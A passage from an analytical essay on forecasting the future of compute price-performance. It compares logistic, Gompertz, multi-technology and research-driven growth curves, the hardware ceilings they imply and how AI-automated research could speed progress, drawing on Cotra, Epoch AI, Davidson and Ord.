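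Cotra also put a limit on algorithmic progress, and in the simplified model that limit matters more than the speed of progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the median moves from 2052 to 2047 with the limits in place and to 2036 without them. The model also has a limit on hardware progress, but over the next 20 years only the limit on algorithms makes much difference.

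Algorithmic progress may be even faster than these reviews assumed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures measure the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, and they include improvements made after the main training run, so they may overstate how fast the frontier advances.

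Alexander concluded that a good method had failed because of one bad parameter. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, argues that the method itself was at fault. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Five such guesses would typically give a total error of less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the product is worthless, even if the others are careful.

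Cotra could base the hardware forecast's starting value and doubling time on market prices, and they turned out to be wrong by modest factors. The ceiling of 1e24 is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and nobody can check it yet, so the success of the price forecast between 2020 and 2025 is not evidence that the ceiling is right.

### If transformative AI arrives early

The ceiling has little effect on the dates in shorter forecasts. *Takeoff speeds update* gives a revised requirement of 2e32 FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, eight years of progress cut this to about 3e28 FLOP by 2030. If a dollar buys 3.3e18 FLOP at the end of 2025, this compute would cost $2.3 billion at the end of 2030 with a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, and $2.5 billion with a ceiling of 1e20. The simplified model without limits on algorithmic progress has a median of 2036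 with either ceiling.

The ceiling still matters in scenarios where these forecasts fail. If algorithmic progress runs out, or the training requirement is near the top of Cotra's range, developers will still be waiting for cheaper compute in the 2060s, and whether it ever becomes cheap enough will depend on how far prices can fall. Although the ceiling is the dominant factor in such scenarios, a forecaster who gives them a 20% chance should give it correspondingly little weight in an overall forecast.

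The ceiling could also matter soon after transformative AI arrives. In the central scenario of *Takeoff speeds update*, AI systems take over research, and hardware efficiency rises by about four orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. Starting from the end-2025 average, that increase would reach 3.3e22 FLOP per dollar, already above the energy limit of conventional 16-bit chips at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Growth on that scale would require a new kind of hardware within a few years, so a forecaster who expects AI to arrive early and then improve explosively still has to estimate the ceiling.

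## When another curve fits better

A logistic forecast combines two assumptions. Engineers keep up a constant pace of improvement, and the ceiling slows them only when they get close to it:

growth rate of P = pace × room left

In the logistic curve, the pace is the constant r and the room left is 1 − P/C. The other curves change one or both of these. To make the curves comparable, every projection here starts at 3.3e18 FLOP per dollar at the end of 2025. Unless stated otherwise, the initial doubling time is 2.5 years and the ceiling is 1e24 FLOP per dollar. With these values, the logistic forecast is 3.4e21 FLOP per dollar at the end of 2050 and 1.0e24 at the end of 2100.

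### Steady doubling with a sudden stop

The simplest rival keeps the pace constant and ignores the ceiling until FLOP per dollar reaches it:

P(t) = the smaller of P0 × 2^(t/T) and C

This curve hits 1e24 in mid-2071, at the logistic's midpoint, and its values for 2050 and 2100 match the logistic's. It suits a hard physical limit, such as the width of an atom. Epoch AI's transistor model works this way, with two such stops. (Its published formula takes the larger of the trend and the limit, where a limit needs the smaller.)

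A forecaster can also choose a date for doubling to end. The transistor model's median date for its second limit is 2033. If doubling ended then, FLOP per dollar would stay at about 3.0e19 for the rest of the century. Applying this date to FLOP per dollar goes beyond the model, which forecasts speed, not price. Epoch AI wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate.

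A forecast covering only a few years doesn't need a curve that levels off. AI 2027 projects growth with a plain exponential that rises 1.35-fold a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and checks it against announced and rumoured chips.

### Growth that slows from the start

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a 2023 condensation of Cotra's report, has the growth rate itself decay by a fixed percentage each year. It defines the decay by the date when growth will have fallen to 5% of its present rate. If that takes D years, then

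growth rate of P = r × 0.05^(t/D)

P(t) = P0 × exp[(r × D / 3.0) × (1 − 0.05^(t/D))]

where 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20. The mechanism is that each improvement is somewhat harder to find than the last, with no sharp limit anywhere. The post concedes that an S-curve would probably be more realistic, but prefers a curve with one fewer parameter to guess. The ceiling follows from r and D.

The post's three slowdown scenarios put the 5% date at 2030, 2050 and 2200. The post describes the 2200 scenario as a rough match for Cotra's six orders of magnitude. That scenario gives 5.3 orders of magnitude from 2020 to 2100, before the post's separate allowance for economic growth. Restarting the scenarios from the end of 2025 gives these results:

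| Growth falls to 5% of its present rate by | End of 2050 (FLOP per dollar) | End of 2100 | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.2e18 | 5.2e18 | 5.2e18 |
| 2050 | 3.0e19 | 3.3e19 | 3.3e19 |
| 2200 | 9.3e20 | 4.0e23 | 3.6e25 |

The 2030 scenario already looks wrong. Under that scenario, growth would have dropped to well under half its original pace by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's spending-weighted average grew by 40% to 49% a year between 2023 and 2025.

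Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, arrives at the same shape from a ceiling. It measures the room left in orders of magnitude:

room left = log(C/P) / log(C/P0)

With a constant pace, this is a Gompertz curve, in which the growth rate decays exponentially. The growth rate has halved by the time FLOP per dollar reaches 1.8e21, halfway in orders of magnitude to a ceiling of 1e24. A logistic at that level is still growing at 99.8% of its full rate. The Gompertz forecast is 6.8e20 for 2050 and 8.8e22 for 2100, still only 9% of the ceiling.

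Unlike a logistic in the logarithm of FLOP per dollar, this curve doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. It does depend on the forecast's starting date, because the room left always equals 1 on that date. In a forecast from 2025, the doubling time reaches 3.1 years by the end of 2035. Restarting the curve then at the original pace resets the doubling time to 2.5 years.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

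The hardware component of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has no single growth equation. It multiplies several trends, some of which stop:

FLOP per dollar = (chip speed × specialisation gain × working life in seconds) / price

- Chip speed follows the transistor model and levels off at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s.
- The specialisation gain covers lower precision, better memory and similar changes. It grows by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in the median run and stops at a factor of 250.
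- Working life is 1.2 / (g + 0.1) years, where g is the annual growth in speed. It is three years when speed grows by 30% a year and 12 years when speed stops growing.
- The price is $5,000, which Epoch AI chose so that the model would give 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2023.

Two formulas in the model's appendix conflict with its explanation. One takes the larger of the specialisation trend and its cap, and the other uses the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's instead of the growth rate. The version above follows the explanation.

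These limits imply a ceiling in FLOP per dollar, though Epoch AI doesn't state one. The low end is 1e14 × 250 × 3.8e8 seconds / $5,000 = 1.9e21 FLOP per dollar, and the high end is 1.9e22. At the median pace, specialisation reaches its cap in 2046, so the forecast is the same for 2050 and 2100. The starting value doesn't affect this forecast, because the limits on speed, life and price are all absolute.

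The cap of 250 is a judgement based on Google's AI chips. The first was 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its day that lacked circuits for AI, and later ones were roughly ten times faster again. The model leaves out the cost of electricity. A chip drawing one kilowatt for 12 years uses about 105,000 kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents each, those cost about $5,300, which is more than the chip. Including electricity would roughly halve the ceiling.

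### One technology after another

A forecaster who expects silicon to run out and something else to replace it can give each technology its own logistic curve. Buyers choose whichever is cheapest, so

P(t) = the largest of P1(t), P2(t), and so on

How smoothly the total grows depends on how far behind the successor is when silicon slows. Suppose silicon levels off at 1.4e20 FLOP per dollar, the higher result from Cotra's list of known improvements. Suppose also that the successor has a ceiling of 1e24, is a hundred times worse than silicon at the end of 2025, and, like silicon, doubles every 2.5 years. It would then take 6.6 doublings, or 16.6 years, to reach silicon's 2025 level.

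Silicon reaches 90% of its ceiling in 2047, and the successor doesn't overtake it until 2056, so price-performance almost stalls for nine years. The forecast for 2050 is 1.3e20, a twenty-fifth of the single logistic's, but the forecast for 2100 is 9.7e23, almost the same as the single logistic's. A successor only ten times worse than silicon would take over in mid-2047, with almost no stall.

This curve is the hardest to fill in with evidence because it needs a starting value for a technology that may not be on sale. One commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* favored spintronics, which stores information in the spin of electrons and could use many of today's manufacturing processes. The commenter also thought the next technology would be one that most people currently dismiss as impractical. If so, a large handicap and a stall are quite likely.

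### Accelerating growth

The main argument of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* is that each S-curve has given way to a faster one. An analyst who looks only at recent GPUs sees a single technology maturing and misses the acceleration across technologies. The corresponding equation has a growth rate that itself grows, at some rate a:

growth rate of P = r × e^(at)

P(t) = P0 × exp[(r/a) × (e^(at) − 1)]

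The post fitted a curve of this kind by eye to a chart that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made popular, with one new point for a $270 AMD graphics card. The fitted curve had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and the doubling time was getting shorter.

A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give only about 180-fold growth in seven years, so the post's forecast of 1,000-fold growth by 2030 relies on further acceleration for the remaining factor of five or six. The author calls the forecast rough, but would not have gone below 100-fold.

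The ordinary exponential fits prices to date better. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, a doubling time of 0.93 years would have raised FLOP per dollar nearly eightfold, but Epoch AI's average rose only 2.5-fold.

The longer record doesn't show steady acceleration either. In Nordhaus's data, the biggest change came around 1945, and the doubling time has since moved in both directions. A former chip designer replying to the post counted six years for the first hundredfold gain from 1997, nine for the next and 11 for the one after that. Those are doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years.

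The post's author answered that prices could fall quickly even if chips don't improve quickly, through economies of scale and better manufacturing. Another commenter thought ending the scarcity of Nvidia's chips, and the high profit margins it allows, could make computation about ten times cheaper. Company accounts suggest much less room for price cuts. The chip designer pointed out that AMD, which makes the card at the end of the trend line, earned $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of sales in 2023, so it could hardly have cut prices. Nvidia had $61 billion in sales and spent $17 billion on production and $9 billion on research. If it had charged only enough to cover those costs, its products would have been 2.3 times cheaper.

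A ceiling matters more, and sooner, for an accelerating curve than for any other. Even without further acceleration, a doubling time of 0.93 years from the end of 2025 gives 4.1e26 FLOP per dollar in 2050. The projection passes Cotra's ceiling in 2042 and the Landauer limit, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2053, so its 2100 value of 6.2e42 is meaningless.

### Progress that depends on research

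All the curves so far depend only on time or on the level already reached. Economists usually assume instead that progress comes from research and gets harder as it goes. *GATE* writes this, before applying its ceiling, as

growth rate of P = θ × (research spending)^λ × P^(−φ)

Here θ sets the overall productivity of research. If λ is below 1, doubling spending less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is above zero, each further gain takes more research.

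Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fitted a similar model to the history of hardware. Each doubling of cumulative research spending, R, has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar:

P(t) = P0 × (R(t)/R0)^5

This is the equation above with λ = 1, which ignores duplication, and φ = 0.2. Cumulative research has to grow by 15% for each doubling of FLOP per dollar. Davidson estimated that annual spending was under $100 billion and that cumulative spending was growing by about 5% a year. If annual spending is $100 billion, that growth rate implies a cumulative total of $2 trillion. The next doubling would then cost about $300 billion, and the tenth from now would cost about $1 trillion.

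The future pace therefore depends on the research budget. Davidson expects spending on hardware research to grow by about 17% a year once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI can do, up to a maximum of 1% of world GDP. Three budgets give very different results if world GDP is $100 trillion and grows by 3% a year. In all three, FLOP per dollar has its own limit of 1e24.

| Annual research spending from the end of 2025 | End of 2050 (FLOP per dollar) | End of 2100 |
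|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.9e20 | 8.0e21 |
| Grows 5% a year | 1.7e21 | 1.0e24 |
| Grows 17% a year to 1% of world GDP | 1.0e24 | 1.0e24 |

With a flat research budget, growth slows from the start even though no physical limit is near. The doubling time lengthens to 6.2 years by 2050 and 13 years by 2100. A forecaster who sees this slowdown could easily mistake a shortage of research for an approaching ceiling.

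The exponent of 5 is a weak assumption because it comes from decades that included several easy gains. If research became half as productive from now on, so that each doubling of cumulative spending gave only 2.5 doublings of FLOP per dollar, the fastest budget in the table would reach 1e24 in about 2105 instead of 2050.

### When AI does the research

Once AI systems can do research, effective research effort can grow much faster than the budget. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, and its contribution multiplies that of human researchers. If spending doubles and automation doubles what each dollar achieves, effort rises fourfold. The supply of laboratories and machinery limits the effect. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

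In the median results of Davidson's simulations, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar shortens as AI gets closer to being able to automate all cognitive work. It is 3.1 years when that point is a decade away, 2.7 years when it is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.3 years in the final year. That last rate would increase FLOP per dollar tenfold if it lasted a full year.

The next table uses Davidson's exponent of 5 to show how this affects the ceiling. In the last two rows, spending grows by 5% a year and AI multiplies research effort from the end of 2035. The dates assume that nothing slows progress before FLOP per dollar reaches the ceiling.

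| Research effort | Reaches 1e20 | Reaches 1e22 | Reaches 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None modelled, doubling every 2.5 years | 2038 | 2054 | 2071 |
| Spending grows 5% a year | 2039 | 2058 | 2076 |
| Spending grows 17% a year to 1% of world GDP | 2034 | 2041 | 2050 |
| AI multiplies effort by 10 | 2036 | 2039 | 2046 |
| AI multiplies effort by 100 | 2036 | 2036 | 2037 |

Reaching 1e24 FLOP per dollar takes only 12.5 times the cumulative research done by 2025, so a large enough increase in research effort would get there decades sooner. The ceiling then matters for near-term forecasts. With steady doubling, lowering the ceiling from 1e24 to 1e20 cuts FLOP per dollar at the end of 2040 by a factor of about two. If AI multiplies research effort by 100 from the end of 2035, the same change in the ceiling cuts that figure by a factor of 10,000.

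These examples ignore delays, and for hardware the delays are long. *GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why this matters. Economists often model self-reinforcing progress in some quantity A as

rate of change of A = k × A^n

Growth is exponential when n is 1. When n is above 1, A grows to infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. In an intermediate case, where the rate of change is A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity.

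Davidson's exponent illustrates the most extreme case. Suppose AI does all hardware research on a fixed budget, and its output is proportional to the computation that budget buys. Then the rate at which FLOP per dollar (P) increases is proportional to P^1.8. Starting at today's pace, P would pass 1e20 after 4.7 years, pass 1e24 four months later, and become infinite at five years.

Ord argues that a singularity also requires the generation time, the time from one AI improvement to the next, to shrink rapidly towards zero. That might happen for a while with software, but chips have to be designed, manufactured and installed, so a vertical curve is a poor model of hardware. Growth could still be very fast if each generation brings a large gain, but it would come in steps at least months apart.

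In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that help one another, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result depends mainly on software, so it doesn't imply that chip prices would collapse on the same schedule. A singularity in a model also doesn't mean that anything real becomes infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it would, and expects some limit to take over first.

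*GATE* sets that limit explicitly, at 1e23 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, five orders of magnitude above its starting value. In its model, chips depreciate by about 30% a year, so they deliver the equivalent of 1/0.3 = 3.3 years of full output over their lifetime. A dollar therefore buys at most 3.3e23 FLOP at peak speed, or 1.3e23 at 40% utilisation, which is about an eighth of Cotra's ceiling. *GATE* also caps the world's total usable computation at 2e38 FLOP a year, based on 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

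Setting a ceiling doesn't determine how quickly AI would approach it. In a review of *GATE*, Greenblatt objected that it was unclear how the model handled falling returns to software research near the limits, or whether AI could change how fast factories are built. Greenblatt thought its assumptions on these questions amounted to ignoring superhuman AI.

Chips may also reach their limits well before software does. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, compared with two for conventional chips and about six for any chips near the Landauer limit. The chip figures are per joule, not per dollar. Combined with software, conventional chips could therefore supply about 14 orders of magnitude, and chips near the Landauer limit about 18.

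### Choosing a curve for the horizon

The curves agree closely for a decade, spread apart over the next few and then partly converge.

| Curve | End of 2035 (FLOP per dollar) | End of 2055 | End of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.3e19 | 1.3e22 | 1.0e24 |
| Steady doubling, sudden stop | 5.3e19 | 1.4e22 | 1.0e24 |
| Gompertz | 4.0e19 | 1.5e21 | 8.8e22 |
| Silicon, then a successor | 3.9e19 | 1.4e20 | 9.7e23 |
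| Research budget flat | 2.5e19 | 3.2e20 | 8.0e21 |
| Research budget rising to 1% of world GDP | 2.2e20 | 1.0e24 | 1.0e24 |

A plain exponential is enough for a ten-year forecast. Except for the curve that assumes a rising research budget, the curves differ by about a factor of two at the end of 2035, which is less than the fourfold difference between using a doubling time of 2 years and one of 3.5 years. A research-driven curve is better, even for ten years, if the forecaster expects a surge in chip research or AI that can do much of that research. A doubling time that kept lengthening or kept shortening over two or three generations of chips, after adjusting for profit margins and number formats, would be evidence against the exponential.

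The choice of curve matters most for forecasts around thirty years ahead. All the curves start from the same value, but by the end of 2055 the highest forecast is about 7,000 times the lowest. A logistic is a reasonable central case, but it leaves out a stall between technologies and a burst of AI-driven research. Giving each of those its own curve and weight, then averaging the resulting probabilities, is better than looking for one compromise curve.

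It will take a long time to distinguish these cases from prices alone. At the end of 2035 the Gompertz curve is 25% below the logistic, about the size of the random error in a yearly average. By the end of 2045 it is lower by a factor of 2.9, which would be hard to miss. Data on research spending could help distinguish the cases sooner. If spending grows quickly for a decade and the doubling time doesn't shorten, Davidson's exponent is too high. If prices stop falling while spending is still rising, a ceiling or a gap between technologies is the more likely cause. In that case, a successor that is already improving faster than silicon would suggest a gap.

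In a forecast eighty years ahead, the ceiling matters more than the path to it. The logistic, the sudden stop, the two-technology curve and the well-funded research curve all end within 3% of one another in 2100 because they share a ceiling. The logistic is the convenient choice, used with a range of ceilings instead of a single one. The main exceptions are the Gompertz curve and the flat-budget curve, which suit someone who expects improvements to keep getting harder without a matching rise in research. Several decades of doubling at a constant rate would count against both. The logistic would look less plausible if growth faded while FLOP per dollar was still thousands of times below any plausible ceiling.
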